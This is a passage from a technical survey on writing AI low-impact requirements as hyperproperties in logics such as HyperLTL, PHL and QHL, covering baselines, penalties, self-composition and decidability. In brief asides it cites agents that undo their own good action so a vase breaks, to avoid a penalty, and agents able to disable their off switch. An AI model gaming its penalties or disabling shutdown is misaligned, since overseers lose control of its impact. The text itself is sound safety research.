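G ⋀ₛ ( s_π′ → ∃ρ. F s_ρ ).

This means that the agent can always still reach the state that the baseline run is in.

For relative reachability, we can use a graph search to find beforehand which states can be reached from each state. We then label each state with can[s] for every state s reachable from it. The requirement becomes G ⋀ₛ (can[s]_π′ → can[s]_π), which needs no branching and therefore fits in HyperLTL. In a random world, can[s] means only that the probability of reaching s is above zero.

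If the baseline is the starting state, the formula doesn't need to refer to a second run, so CTL* is enough. For each state s that was reachable at the start, the requirement is A(G own → G EF s).

### HyperPCTL and PHL: comparing policies

HyperPCTL gives names to starting states, so that a formula can compare probabilities between them. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour designed it for Markov chains, and Ábrahám and colleagues extended it to MDPs. A formula for an MDP first quantifies over policies and then over states, where s(σ) means that the system starts in state s and follows policy σ. After the quantifiers come conditions on the states and comparisons between probabilities, which the formula can add, subtract and multiply. With this we can write

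∀σ. ∀σ₀. ∀s(σ). ∀s₀(σ₀). ( start_s ∧ start_s₀ ∧ P(G idle_s₀) = 1 ) → |P(F broken_s) − P(F broken_s₀)| ≤ ε.

PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic) appeared at the same conference. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, quantify over policies and then over the paths that a policy can produce, so ∀π:σ means "for every path π of policy σ". A PHL formula combines two kinds of conditions. HyperCTL* formulas describe named paths without probabilities, and probabilistic conditions compare a weighted sum of probabilities with a constant. Within P( ), each label carries the name of a policy instead of a path. The requirement becomes

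∀σ. ∀σ₀. (∀π:σ₀. G idle_π) → |P(F broken_σ) − P(F broken_σ₀)| ≤ ε,

where the absolute value is shorthand for two inequalities. In words: for any two policies σ and σ₀, if σ₀ does nothing on all its paths, then the probability that the vase breaks under σ differs from that under σ₀ by at most ε. Gerlach and colleagues have a single operator, ≈_ε, for such comparisons.

The two formulas identify the baseline differently but give the same result. If some path of σ₀ contains an action other than doing nothing, that action occurs after finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so the probability of always doing nothing is less than 1.

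If the robot reaches a state where it can't idle, no policy meets the condition on σ₀, and the whole formula is true whatever the robot does. One should therefore also check ∃σ₀. ∀π:σ₀. G idle_π.

Because the formula begins with ∀σ, it covers every policy the robot could follow. The three actions in our running example give probabilities of breakage between 0.5 and 0.55, and so does any random choice among them, so the formula holds for ε = 0.05. If the robot could also smash the vase, the formula would fail, even for a robot that never did so. To check a single policy, we can build it into the model. We can also ask whether a useful low-impact policy exists:

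∃σ. P(F clean_σ) ≥ 0.9 ∧ ∀σ₀. ( (∀π:σ₀. G idle_π) → |P(F broken_σ) − P(F broken_σ₀)| ≤ ε )

For rare disasters, limiting the ratio of the two probabilities is often better than limiting their difference, because a tolerance of 0.02 on the difference would let a robot raise the probability of a disaster from 0.001 to 0.021. Dimitrova and colleagues use a ratio to express differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the answers from a database. A similar limit for a robot is P(F disaster_σ) − 1.5 · P(F disaster_σ₀) ≤ 0, which lets the robot raise the risk by at most half.

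Like HyperPCTL, PHL pairs runs independently when a formula mentions both policies inside one P( ). If the states record the outside events, however, we can recover shared-randomness pairing. We count only the pairs in which the gust has the same direction g, and correct for how rarely two separate gusts agree:

Σ_g (1/p(g)) · P( F( g_σ ∧ g_σ₀ ∧ ¬(broken_σ ↔ broken_σ₀) ) ) ≤ ε

Here p(g) is the probability of g, and ↔ means "if and only if". Both gusts come from the left with probability 1/4 and both from the right with probability 1/4. For moving the vase, the outcomes always differ, so the sum is 2 · 1/4 + 2 · 1/4 = 1. For dusting, the outcomes differ only in one-tenth of the pairs where both gusts come from the right, so the sum is 2 · 1/4 · 0.1 = 0.05. Shared-randomness pairing gave the same values earlier. The method works only if the robot cannot influence the events. The formula also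 needs one term for every possible sequence of events, so it grows quickly with time.

PHL's branching rule also differs from that of HyperCTL*. A nested path quantifier branches from the latest path of the same policy, so one formula can branch from both the agent's run and the baseline run. The new path still follows that policy, so it shows only what the robot might do next under it. The robot's abilities include what it could do under other policies, so they still require labels like can[s].

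### A lane change and two warehouse robots

Two of the examples in the PHL paper are close to low-impact requirements. The first, "action cause", concerns a car on a highway that enters the opposite lane (action b) while another car is approaching (condition p). Does this make an accident (e) more likely? Dimitrova and colleagues write

∃σ₁. ∃σ₂. ( ∀π₁:σ₁. ∀π₂:σ₂. G ¬(p_π₁ ∧ X b_π₁) ∧ ψ ) ∧ P(F e_σ₁) < P(F e_σ₂),

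where

ψ = ( ⋀ₐ (X a_π₁ ↔ X a_π₂) ∨ (p_π₂ ∧ X b_π₂) ) W ⋁_q ¬(q_π₁ ↔ q_π₂).

In ψ, a stands for any action and q for any label that isn't an action. The formula means that there are two policies, σ₁ and σ₂, that meet three conditions. Policy σ₁ never enters the opposite lane when a car is approaching. As long as the two runs look the same, the policies differ only when σ₂ enters that lane. An accident is more likely under σ₂ than under σ₁.

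The baseline here is the same driving without one kind of action, rather than inaction. This is useful for a car because doing nothing on a highway is dangerous. However, ψ stops restricting the policies once the two runs look different, so the higher risk may come partly from how σ₂ drives after changing lanes.

The other example, "plan non-interference", concerns two robots in a warehouse that may be heading for the same place. The requirement is that robot 2 should make little difference to whether robot 1 succeeds:

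∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. ( ∀π₁:σ₁. ∀π₂:σ₂. G(move1_π₁ ↔ move1_π₂) ) → P(F(goal1_σ₁ ∧ ¬goal2_σ₁)) − P(F(goal1_σ₂ ∧ ¬goal2_σ₂)) ≤ ε

Each policy here is a joint plan for both robots. If robot 1 makes the same moves in two joint plans, its probability of being at the goal without robot 2 may differ by at most ε. This is a low-impact requirement for robot 2, but it compares robot 2's plans with each other instead of with inaction. We can add the inaction baseline by requiring robot 2 to do nothing in σ₂, and then limit the difference in both directions. If every plan of robot 2 is within ε of doing nothing, any two of its plans are within 2ε of each other, so the two versions differ by at most a factor of two in the tolerance.

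The condition on robot 1 covers every pair of paths, so robot 1 has to make the same sequence of moves on all of them, whatever happens by chance. If robot 1 steps aside when robot 2 blocks its way, it doesn't meet the condition. For a low-impact requirement, it is better to include other agents' reactions in the world model, as with the neighbour who throws away the vase.

### Distances, discounting and sums

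Many impact measures give a number, whereas the labels in these logics are only true or false. If the number depends only on the agent's current state and the baseline's current state, and there are finitely many states, we can calculate it for every pair of states and let the formula forbid the pairs above the tolerance. In the earlier world with four states (edge, middle, cupboard and broken), a limit of 1/2 on relative reachability becomes

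G ¬( (cupboard_π ∨ broken_π) ∧ (edge_π′ ∨ middle_π′) ).

The agent's vase may never be locked away or broken while the baseline's vase is still on the shelf. The formula leaves out relative reachability's sum over all states because the calculation already includes it. The same method works for attainable utility. But the list of pairs of states can be very long. A room with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states and therefore about 10¹⁸ pairs.

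How the differences at separate steps are combined also matters. *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games* (2019) lists several distances between whole runs. The table applies three of them to a robot that immediately borrows a vase for three steps and to one that immediately destroys it. The difference at each step is 1 if the owner has an intact vase in the baseline run but not in the robot's run.

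| Distance between the runs | Borrowed for three steps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference at any step | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted sum, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before | 2.71 | 10 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1 |

HyperLTL can limit the largest difference with a list of forbidden pairs. It can also limit the number of steps at which the runs differ, using a formula that Finkbeiner gives for error-resistant codes:

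Ham(d, π, π′) = (V_π = V_π′) W ( V_π ≠ V_π′ ∧ X Ham(d − 1, π, π′) ), with Ham(−1, π, π′) = false

Ham holds if the two runs differ at no more than d steps. A low-impact requirement uses Ham without negation, while the formula for codes negates it because code words have to differ in many places. With d = 3, the robot may borrow the vase for three steps but may not destroy it.

A discounted sum is harder, but later steps count for so little that we can ignore them. With a discount factor of 0.9 and differences of at most 1, the steps after the first 66 add less than 0.01 in total, so a formula about only the first 66 is accurate to within 0.01, although it could be extremely long. HyperLTL cannot limit a long-run average, because tracking an average requires an unlimited count and any LTL formula can be checked with finite memory.

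Discounting is easier in the probabilistic logics. Suppose that the world stops at each step with probability 1 − γ and then keeps its last state. The probability that it stops with a broken vase is

P(F(stopped ∧ broken)) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the vase is broken at step t),

which is a discounted sum. PHL can compare this probability under the two policies, though early and late differences may cancel out.

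Signal logics handle quantities like temperature by comparing real numbers directly. *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) describes one of them, HyperSTL, which works with sets of continuous signals. In a logic of this kind, G[0,60] |temp_π − temp_π′| ≤ 2 could mean that a room stays within two degrees of its baseline temperature for the next hour. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, 2019) adds probabilities in a logic called HyperPSTL. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) extends HyperLTL with an operator that counts runs. The operator can limit the number of ways things might go wrong, but it doesn't account for how likely each one is.

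The best fit for an average deviation is Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), which Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, introduced in August 2026. QHL replaces "for every run" and "there is a run" with averages, maximums and minimums over runs. One of their examples measures how much a smartcard's power consumption reveals about its secret key:

MAX π₁. E π₂~same(π₁, π₂). powerDist(π₁, π₂)

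E stands for the expected value, and the part after ~ restricts π₂ to runs with the same input text as π₁. The formula gives the expected difference in power consumption, in millivolts, for the worst choice of π₁.

We can build a Markov chain that first picks the agent's policy or the baseline policy at random, and then write

E π~agent(π). E π′~R(π, π′). d(π, π′) ≤ ε,

where R means that π′ is a baseline run with the same outside events as π. This is the average deviation under shared-randomness pairing, and no correction for the probability of each gust is necessary. If we replace the outer E with MAX, the result for dusting rises from 0.05 to 1, because in the worst run the robot drops a vase that would have survived. Ahmadian and Torfah leave branching for future work, so QHL cannot express abilities unless d already includes them.

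### Harmless delays

HyperLTL compares runs in lockstep, so a short delay can count as a permanent change. Suppose a lighthouse lamp switches between on and off at every step, and a robot once delays it by one step. From then on, the lamp is on in the delayed run whenever it is off in the run without the delay. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a security example in which a program produces the same sequence of outputs in two runs, but one run first writes to an extra variable, so its outputs come a step late. The program is harmless but violates the HyperLTL version of observational determinism.

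*A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) solves this by letting one run wait for another. The motivation was that the speed of software depends on the compiler, the hardware and whatever else is running. In the version that Beutner and Finkbeiner use, β ▷ π means that β is a stuttering of π, a copy in which each state may repeat finitely many times. For low impact, we can write

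∀π. ∀π′. ∃β ▷ π. ∃β′ ▷ π′. ( G own_β ∧ G idle_β′ ) → G(V_β = V_β′).

This requires the protected variables to go through the same sequence of values in both runs, but not necessarily at the same times. The lighthouse robot satisfies it, but so does a robot that delays an ambulance for an hour.

It is safer to set a limit on the delay. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) suggests distances based on inserting or deleting steps. For a single delay of one step, we can stay within HyperLTL and require

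(V_π = V_π′) W G(X V_π = V_π′),

where X V_π stands for the values at the next step of π. The runs agree until some point, and from then on the agent's run is exactly one step behind. Longer delays up to a fixed limit need longer formulas of the same kind.

If stuttering makes β repeat a state, it also repeats the wind in that state, so the two copies may no longer have the same wind at the same time. Stuttering HyperLTL can avoid this problem. According to *Expressiveness and Decidability of Temporal Logics for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2022), each of its temporal operators has a set of formulas that determines which repeated steps to skip, and with an empty set the operator works as in HyperLTL. We can therefore compare the wind at every step and the vase only when its condition changes.

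Other logics handle waiting differently. In asynchronous HyperLTL, one chooses the stuttering after seeing both complete runs. *HyperATL* (2022) replaces this choice with a strategy, which gives a stricter test for many formulas, and anything that passes it also satisfies the original formula. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* covers asynchronous comparisons with a logic that quantifies over sets of runs. *Introducing Asynchronicity to Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2023) extends HyperPCTL with policies that decide when a run should wait. Many low-impact requirements don't need this extension, because P(F broken) is the same whether the vase breaks now or an hour later.

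### Which logic for which measure?

The table shows where limits on the published impact measures fit. "Calculated beforehand" means the number comes from the world model and the formula contains only the resulting labels or forbidden pairs.

| Impact measure | Suitable logic | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted changes; starting state with plain distance | LTL | nothing |
| Inaction with plain distance, for every pair of runs | HyperLTL | outside events in the states |
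| Inaction with plain distance, on average; harm rate of Li and colleagues | QHL, or PHL for short runs | outside events in the states |
| Stepwise inaction with plain distance | HyperCTL* | actions and outside events in the states |
| Inaction with unreachability | HyperCTL* if only possibility matters, otherwise HyperLTL | for HyperLTL, distances calculated beforehand |
| Inaction with relative reachability or attainable utility | HyperLTL | distances calculated beforehand |
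| Armstrong and Levinstein's largest change in probability | HyperPCTL or PHL | one comparison for every combination of values |
| Heitzig and Potham's power; empowerment in a random world | LTL | a value for each state, calculated beforehand |

The future-tasks measure can be written in HyperLTL only after someone has decided how to pair the agent's hypothetical futures with the baseline's. None of these logics provides a way to infer the chance events behind a particular observed run, so determining whether a robot caused an observed breakage still requires a causal model and a logic such as PCFTL.

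## When can the comparison be replaced by an ordinary single-run check?

Several of these formulas become simpler if someone does part of the comparison beforehand. In a known world, one can often remove the second run from the requirement, leaving a penalty, a threshold or a rule for single runs that ordinary tools can handle. This doesn't contradict the proof with worlds A, B and C, which rules out only a condition that works in every world.

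### A penalty for each action

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so both runs share everything up to the current state s. If we know the world model, the comparison depends only on s and the action a. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

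where ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected total of the i-th auxiliary reward after action a in state s. They rescale this penalty and subtract a multiple of it from the task reward. The result is an ordinary reward function, which standard methods can optimise.

We can get a requirement with tolerance ε by deleting every action whose penalty exceeds ε. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0, so every state keeps at least one action.

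In the world where the vase can be at the edge of the shelf, in the middle, in the cupboard or broken, we can use a version based on relative reachability. For each of these four states, we take the highest probability of ever reaching it after the action and measure how far it falls below the highest probability after waiting. The penalty is the average shortfall, with any increase counted as 0. If the vase is at the edge, waiting leaves a probability of 1/2 for each of the edge, the middle and the cupboard, and 1 for broken. Locking the vase away leaves 1 for the cupboard and 0 for the rest, so the penalty is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

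| Where the vase is | Action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | wait, dust, or move to the middle | 0 |
| Edge | lock away | 1/2 |
| Middle | leave alone, or move back to the edge | 0 |
| Middle | lock away | 3/4 |

With a tolerance of 1/4, the requirement becomes "never lock the vase away", which one can check on each run separately.

The table also shows that a robot gets no penalty if it moves the vase from the middle back to the edge and then waits until the wind breaks it, because the move is reversible and waiting is the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues close this gap by continuing both runs with inaction, which still gives one number for each state and action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for moving the vase back to the edge rises from 0 to about 0.61.

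Turner and colleagues describe a similar gap for an agent that can disable its off switch. A one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because the agent could still disable the switch after doing nothing for one step. A comparison with an actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for their discount factor of 0.996. In their experiments, the version without longer comparisons failed this test.

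Longer comparisons can still fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. A strict tolerance would instead forbid opening the door at all, even for an agent that always closes it.

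*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the calculation requires an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary reward. It also notes that the original method has no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often violations occur.

### A threshold on a probability

If the requirement compares probabilities and the baseline is one fixed policy, the baseline contributes only a number. In our running example, the vase breaks with probability 0.5 if the robot does nothing. The requirement that the robot raise this probability by at most ε becomes

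P(the vase breaks) ≤ 0.5 + ε.

With ε = 0.05, dusting just passes and smashing the vase fails. If the requirement also limits decreases, it needs a second threshold at 0.5 − ε. A tester can estimate how often the vase breaks by running only the agent, not the baseline.

Gerlach and colleagues explain that the reduction works because, once we fix the policies, we can calculate each probability separately on the original MDP. A requirement on pairs of runs, such as "the two vases are always in the same condition", can't be split into separate calculations like this.

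The starting state must also be known. If the vase may start in several places, each place needs its own threshold. If we compare probabilities separately for each wind direction, each direction also needs its own threshold. The probability must be at least 1 − ε for a gust from the left and at most ε for one from the right.

Unlike the rule about the cupboard, a threshold is a condition on the whole policy, so no single run can violate it. A score for each run can't replace it either. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function that assigns a number to each run can express the objective of making a certain run occur with at least a given probability, with no preference for higher probabilities. If the run scores higher than the alternatives, making it more likely raises the expected score even above the threshold. Training an agent under such a requirement therefore requires imposing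 the threshold as a separate constraint.

### A fixed baseline run

In a deterministic world, doing nothing produces a single sequence of states b₀, b₁, b₂, …, which we can calculate once. The requirement is then

d(sₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε at every time t,

which is a trace property. If the world has finitely many states, the baseline sequence eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from there. A finite table is therefore enough, even for infinite runs.

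Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt breaks at step 3 if nobody touches it. With zero tolerance, the requirement becomes "the vase is whole before step 3 and broken from then on", so a robot that rescues the vase violates it. The original comparison also forbids the rescue, but this fault is easier to see when the condition is written out.

Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem, which they call offsetting, in a small world where an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt. With the inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had done nothing. This stops the penalty for differing from the baseline.

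The reduction also works in a random world if the runs record the outside events and we know how they would affect an untouched vase. In the running example, the vase breaks without the robot exactly when the gust comes from the left. The shared-randomness requirement with zero tolerance therefore becomes "the vase ends up broken if and only if the gust came from the left". Moving the vase violates this in every run. Dusting violates it only in the runs where the robot drops a vase that the wind would not have broken. The robot must not be able to influence the wind; otherwise, the recorded gust might not be the one that would have come without the robot.

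### Two copies of the world

Self-composition keeps the second run but makes it part of a larger system. Clarkson and Schneider define the product S × S as the set of all pairs of runs of a system S, advancing in lockstep, and Sᵏ as the same construction with k copies. From any k-safety hyperproperty **K**, they construct a safety property K′ such that

S satisfies **K** exactly when Sᵏ satisfies K′.

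For low impact, one copy follows the agent's policy, the other does nothing, and both receive the same outside events. Each state of the product is a pair (s, s′), and the product must never reach a pair with a deviation above ε. If the robot moves the vase and the gust comes from the left, the product reaches the pair (intact, broken), so an ordinary search for forbidden states finds the violation.

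The product also works with probabilities. If both copies share each random gust, we can require that the product reach a forbidden pair with probability at most ε. This gives the same values as shared-randomness pairing.

The main drawback is the number of states to check. A model with a million states has a trillion pairs of states, and three copies have 10¹⁸ combinations. The earlier formula that limits a robot's influence to two bits compares five runs, so it would have 10³⁰ combinations. However, a search only has to visit pairs that can occur. If the undisturbed world passes through only 1,000 of its million states, there are at most a billion pairs.

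One can also find an invariant instead of checking the pairs one by one. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every joint step. For a robot that sweeps the floor, it might be "the two worlds agree on everything except the dust and the robot's position". If every joint step preserves this condition, the vase can never differ between the two copies. Clarkson and Schneider note that this proof method is relatively complete for safety properties, and self-composition extends it to k-safety.

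Another version runs the copies one after the other. We could simulate a day with the robot, store the result, simulate the same day without it, and compare the two results. This requires the runs to end, and comparing only final results misses any damage that the robot repairs before the end.

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues is also a form of self-composition, although they don't use the term. They run the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken. Then two hypothetical agents pursue the same goal, one from the agent's state and one from the baseline state. Whichever reaches the goal first waits for the other. The reward comes only when both have reached it, so the reward depends on a pair of states.

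In a deterministic world, this calculation doesn't need the pairs, because the value of the joint task is the smaller of the two separate values. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that in such a world, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. The agent therefore has no incentive to take food away from a person just to keep it available for a later task, as it would if it could earn the reward without the baseline run.

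Self-composition cannot check every safety hyperproperty, because some are not k-safety for any k. An example from Clarkson and Schneider is a system that splits secrets into shares and must never reveal all the shares of any secret, however many shares it has. No fixed number of copies of the system is enough to check this. Comparisons of probabilities can have the same problem, but a threshold avoids it in that case.

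### Requirements that resist

Thresholds can still work when a requirement compares the agent with every policy in a fixed set, rather than with one baseline policy, because only the lowest and highest baseline probabilities matter. For example, if these are 0.45 and 0.5, an agent stays within 0.1 of every baseline when its own probability is between 0.4 and 0.55.

Replacing the comparison with a single-run check is difficult when the baseline depends on the agent's policy. In the lane-change example, each way of driving has its own baselines, so no threshold calculated in advance works for all of them. A search for a safe policy has to consider pairs of policies.

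Clarkson and Schneider's reduction to a single-run check doesn't apply to requirements of the form "for every agent run there is a similar baseline run", because no pair of runs can prove a violation.

*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends self-composition to these rules by adding a refinement mapping, which constructs the matching run. Suppose the robot moves the vase to the other shelf and only the vase's condition matters. For each agent run, the baseline run with the opposite gust has the same outcome, so the mapping reverses the gust. It is then enough to check that the constructed run is a real baseline run and matches the agent's. However, someone has to find the mapping, and failing to find one doesn't prove a violation. The paper leaves out requirements about probability, which would need a probability measure on the runs.

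### Can one reward work in every world?

A requirement meant for any world model is the hardest to reduce to a single-run check. Skalse and Abate showed earlier (Theorem 3) that, for a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) and any given transition function τ, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as R◇ (*contingent equivalence*). But no single ordinary reward does so under every τ (*robust equivalence*), unless R◇ is vacuous.

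A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward ranks policies in the same order as it does under every τ. A vacuous modal reward can still depend on τ. For instance, doubling a reward in windy worlds doesn't change how it ranks the policies.

The proof is short. For a known τ, we can define R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ), which is an ordinary reward because τ is fixed. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous". The main question is therefore whether a particular requirement is vacuous.

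The earlier example of cupboards with and without a key shows that no single ordinary reward can capture reversibility. Suppose R◇ is −1 whenever the robot enters a state from which it can never return to the start, and 0 otherwise. One policy locks the vase away and then waits forever, while another moves it to the middle of the shelf and leaves it there. R◇ gives both policies the same total if there is a key, but gives the second a higher total if there is not. Neither policy ever uses a key, so any ordinary reward gives each policy the same total in both worlds and must rank the two policies the same way in both.

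With an explicit world model, a graph search can find the states from which return is possible, which removes most of the work that Skalse and Abate object to. They also sketch a method for agents without a model, in which the agent learns how well it could perform auxiliary tasks, such as returning to the start, and its reward depends on these estimates. For example, one can multiply the task reward by a function that is 0 when return is impossible. The same rule works in many worlds, but the agent has to learn new estimates in each. Skalse and Abate have not implemented or tested this method.

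### Is "hyperproperty" only a label?

The guaranteed-safe scheme always assumes a known world model. If such a model allows all these reductions, one could object that calling low impact a hyperproperty adds nothing. Lamport and Schneider strengthen the objection by showing that existing tools for the temporal logic TLA, which engineers have used in industry for two decades, can check a large class of hyperproperties. Schneider (2021), who helped introduce the term "hyperproperty", wrote that "new methods are not necessary!" in slides for a talk with the same title as their paper.

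The objection is largely right about tools, but the classification still helps in choosing among them. Two copies of the system are enough to check a 2-safety requirement, but if the requirement has the form "for every run there is another", someone must also supply a way to construct the matching run.

A reduction replaces the comparison with a condition calculated from one model, so the condition may no longer be right if the world changes. "The vase breaks with probability at most 0.55" is a low-impact requirement only while the baseline probability is 0.5. If the weather changes and an untouched vase would break with probability 0.9, the robot would violate this limit by doing nothing. If the baseline probability falls to 0.1, the robot may raise it by 0.45. "Never lock the vase away" becomes too strict if someone finds a key to the cupboard. In each case, somebody has to notice the change,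 repeat the calculation, and trust the new result.

Self-composition is less vulnerable to this problem. A program can rebuild the product from the new model, and the condition that the two vases be in the same state doesn't change. With ability-based measures, the program also has to recalculate the abilities.

Keeping the comparison explicit can also simplify a proof. Other researchers had used TLA to prove that PharOS, a real-time operating system, satisfies observational determinism, but they needed an extra variable to record the history of each execution. Lamport and Schneider show how to prove the same result with two copies and no extra variable.

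In guaranteed-safe AI, a certificate proving that the vase breaks with probability at most 0.55 doesn't show that 0.55 was the right limit. It is safer to write the comparison with the baseline into the specification and let the verifier derive the limit, so that the certificate also covers the derivation.

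## When is checking decidable, and what does it cost?

A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. Whether a low-impact requirement is decidable depends on whether we want to check one given policy against the baseline, prove that every policy the robot could follow meets the requirement, or find a policy that meets it.

Checking a given policy is the easiest task, because the policy leaves no choices open. Proving that every policy meets a requirement involves searching for one that violates it, and finding a good policy also involves a search. Policies may use memory and randomness, so there are infinitely many of them, and no algorithm can try them all.

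### Models without probabilities

A model without probabilities lists what can happen but not how likely it is. For finite models of this kind, an algorithm can check any HyperLTL formula. Finkbeiner explains that the amount of computation needed depends mainly on how often the formula alternates between "for every run" and "there is a run".

The basic algorithm negates the formula, so that the formula describes a violation, and builds an automaton that reads several runs side by side. It then removes the quantifiers one by one, starting with the innermost. To remove "there is a run", the automaton guesses that run step by step while following the model. The algorithm can't remove "for every run" as directly, so it rewrites "every run has this property" as "no run lacks it". This requires the automaton's complement, which accepts exactly what the original rejects and can be exponentially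 larger.

A requirement that compares every agent run with every baseline run needs no complement. A violation consists of one agent run and one baseline run with the same wind, and the automaton can guess both. It stores only the current pair of states, which takes about 60 bits for a model with a billion states. Problems that need so little memory belong to a class called NL, and algorithms can solve all of them in polynomial time, although the number of pairs can still be very large.

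If each agent run only has to match some baseline run, a violation is an agent run that matches none. To find one, an automaton reads the agent run and tracks every state that a matching baseline run could be in. A model with 30 states has 2³⁰ possible sets of such states, about a billion, but storing one set takes only 30 bits. The check may therefore take exponential time, but it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, which puts it in the class PSPACE.

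| Alternations | Example | Cost in the size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every agent run is close to every baseline run with the same outside events | NL |
| 1 | Every agent run is close to some baseline run | PSPACE |
| 2 | For every agent run, some baseline run is close to all agent runs with the same outside events as that agent run | exponential space |
| 3 | One more alternation | doubly exponential space |

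These bounds are exact, meaning each row contains some of the hardest problems in its class. Complexity also depends on the length of the formula. Each alternation adds another exponential, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the complexity for all formulas, but low-impact formulas rarely need more than one alternation.

The stepwise inaction baseline places a quantifier inside G without adding a quantifier alternation. A violation consists of an agent run, a moment in that run, and a branch that starts at that moment, and the algorithm can guess all three. Reachability measures add only the graph search mentioned earlier.

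Some models are much easier to check. If a task has a deadline and each state records the time, the model has no cycles. Checking that every agent run matches some baseline run is then in the class coNP, which means that a violation has a short proof, the unmatched agent run, that one can check in polynomial time. If the model is a tree, it has only one run per leaf, so even formulas with many alternations take little computation relative to the size of the tree. But the tree may be huge, since 20 successive yes-or-no events produce about a million leaves.

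Explaining a violation can take more computation than finding it. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) study how to compute the cause of an effect in an observed run. Roughly, the cause is the smallest condition such that the most similar runs without it also lack the effect. Even for a simple effect such as "the vase breaks at some point", the automaton that describes the cause can be exponentially larger than the world model. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because it would still have to output an automaton of that size.

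### Finding a policy without probabilities

Synthesis, which means constructing a system that satisfies a formula, is undecidable for HyperLTL. According to Finkbeiner, this is true even for formulas that use only "for every run". Such a formula can require a component's outputs to be the same in two runs until the component observes a difference between them, so the component can't use information that only other components have. A formula can therefore describe a team of controllers that each observe only part of the situation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a team can succeed.

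The low-impact requirement with an inaction baseline also uses only "for every run", but it avoids this problem because only one of its two runs depends on the unknown policy. If outside events determine the baseline run and the robot can observe them, it can work out as it acts what condition the vase would have been in without its actions. Finding a policy then becomes a game on pairs of states, in which the robot chooses actions, the wind determines events, and the robot loses if the deviation ever exceeds ε. Standard algorithms solve such games in polynomial time.

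Finding a policy that satisfies an arbitrary HyperLTL formula becomes decidable if the policy can only remove some of the actions the model allows in each state. There are then finitely many candidates, and an algorithm can check each one.

### One given policy in a random world

Combining an MDP with a finite-memory policy gives a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a world state and a memory state. If the world has 1,000 states and the policy has 10 memory states, the chain has at most 10,000 states. The baseline gives a second chain, and we can put both into one model with two starting states. If a policy has unbounded memory, the chain may be infinite, and the results below don't apply.

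Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that HyperPCTL is decidable on finite Markov chains. For a formula that quantifies over n starting states, their algorithm builds n copies of the chain and works through the formula from the inside out, marking which combinations of states satisfy each part. To find the probability p(s) of eventually breaking the vase from state s, it solves the linear equations

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′),

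where the sum covers all next states s′. The value is 1 in states where the vase is broken and 0 in states from which it can never break.

For a fixed formula, the algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the chain. It needs memory exponential in the number of quantifiers, and Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour leave open whether polynomial memory is enough. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Their proof uses a chain with only two states, which stand for "true" and "false", and each quantifier sets the value of one logical variable. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of quantifiers. A low-impact formula usually has only two, one for the agent and one for the baseline.

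Checking a given policy under shared-randomness pairing is also decidable, because the same kind of equations give the probability that self-composition with shared outside events reaches a forbidden pair.

### Why two logics for MDPs are undecidable

Some questions about all policies are easy. To check that the vase breaks with probability at most 0.55 under every policy, we only need to check a policy that maximizes this probability. In a finite MDP, some memoryless deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. Such a policy takes the same action every time it is in a given state, so there are only finitely many of them.

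HyperPCTL can also express properties that can't be checked by looking only at the extreme policies. Ábrahám and colleagues consider the statement that under every policy, a certain probability is either below or above 0.5. This is true only if no policy makes the probability exactly 0.5. Checking it means searching for a policy that gives this intermediate value, even though the formula begins with "for all policies".

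Dimitrova and colleagues start their proof that PHL is undecidable from a probabilistic Büchi automaton. The automaton reads an infinite sequence of letters and moves to a random next state after each one, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It accepts a sequence if the probability that it visits marked states infinitely often is above zero. The emptiness problem asks whether the automaton accepts no sequences, and no algorithm can solve it for every such automaton.

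Dimitrova and colleagues turn the machine into an MDP. The letters become actions, and each state of the MDP records the machine's state and the last letter. A policy thus chooses the letters, and chance moves the machine. However, an ordinary policy can look at the machine's state before it chooses the next letter, while a sequence must be fixed in advance. The formula therefore has to make the policy blind:

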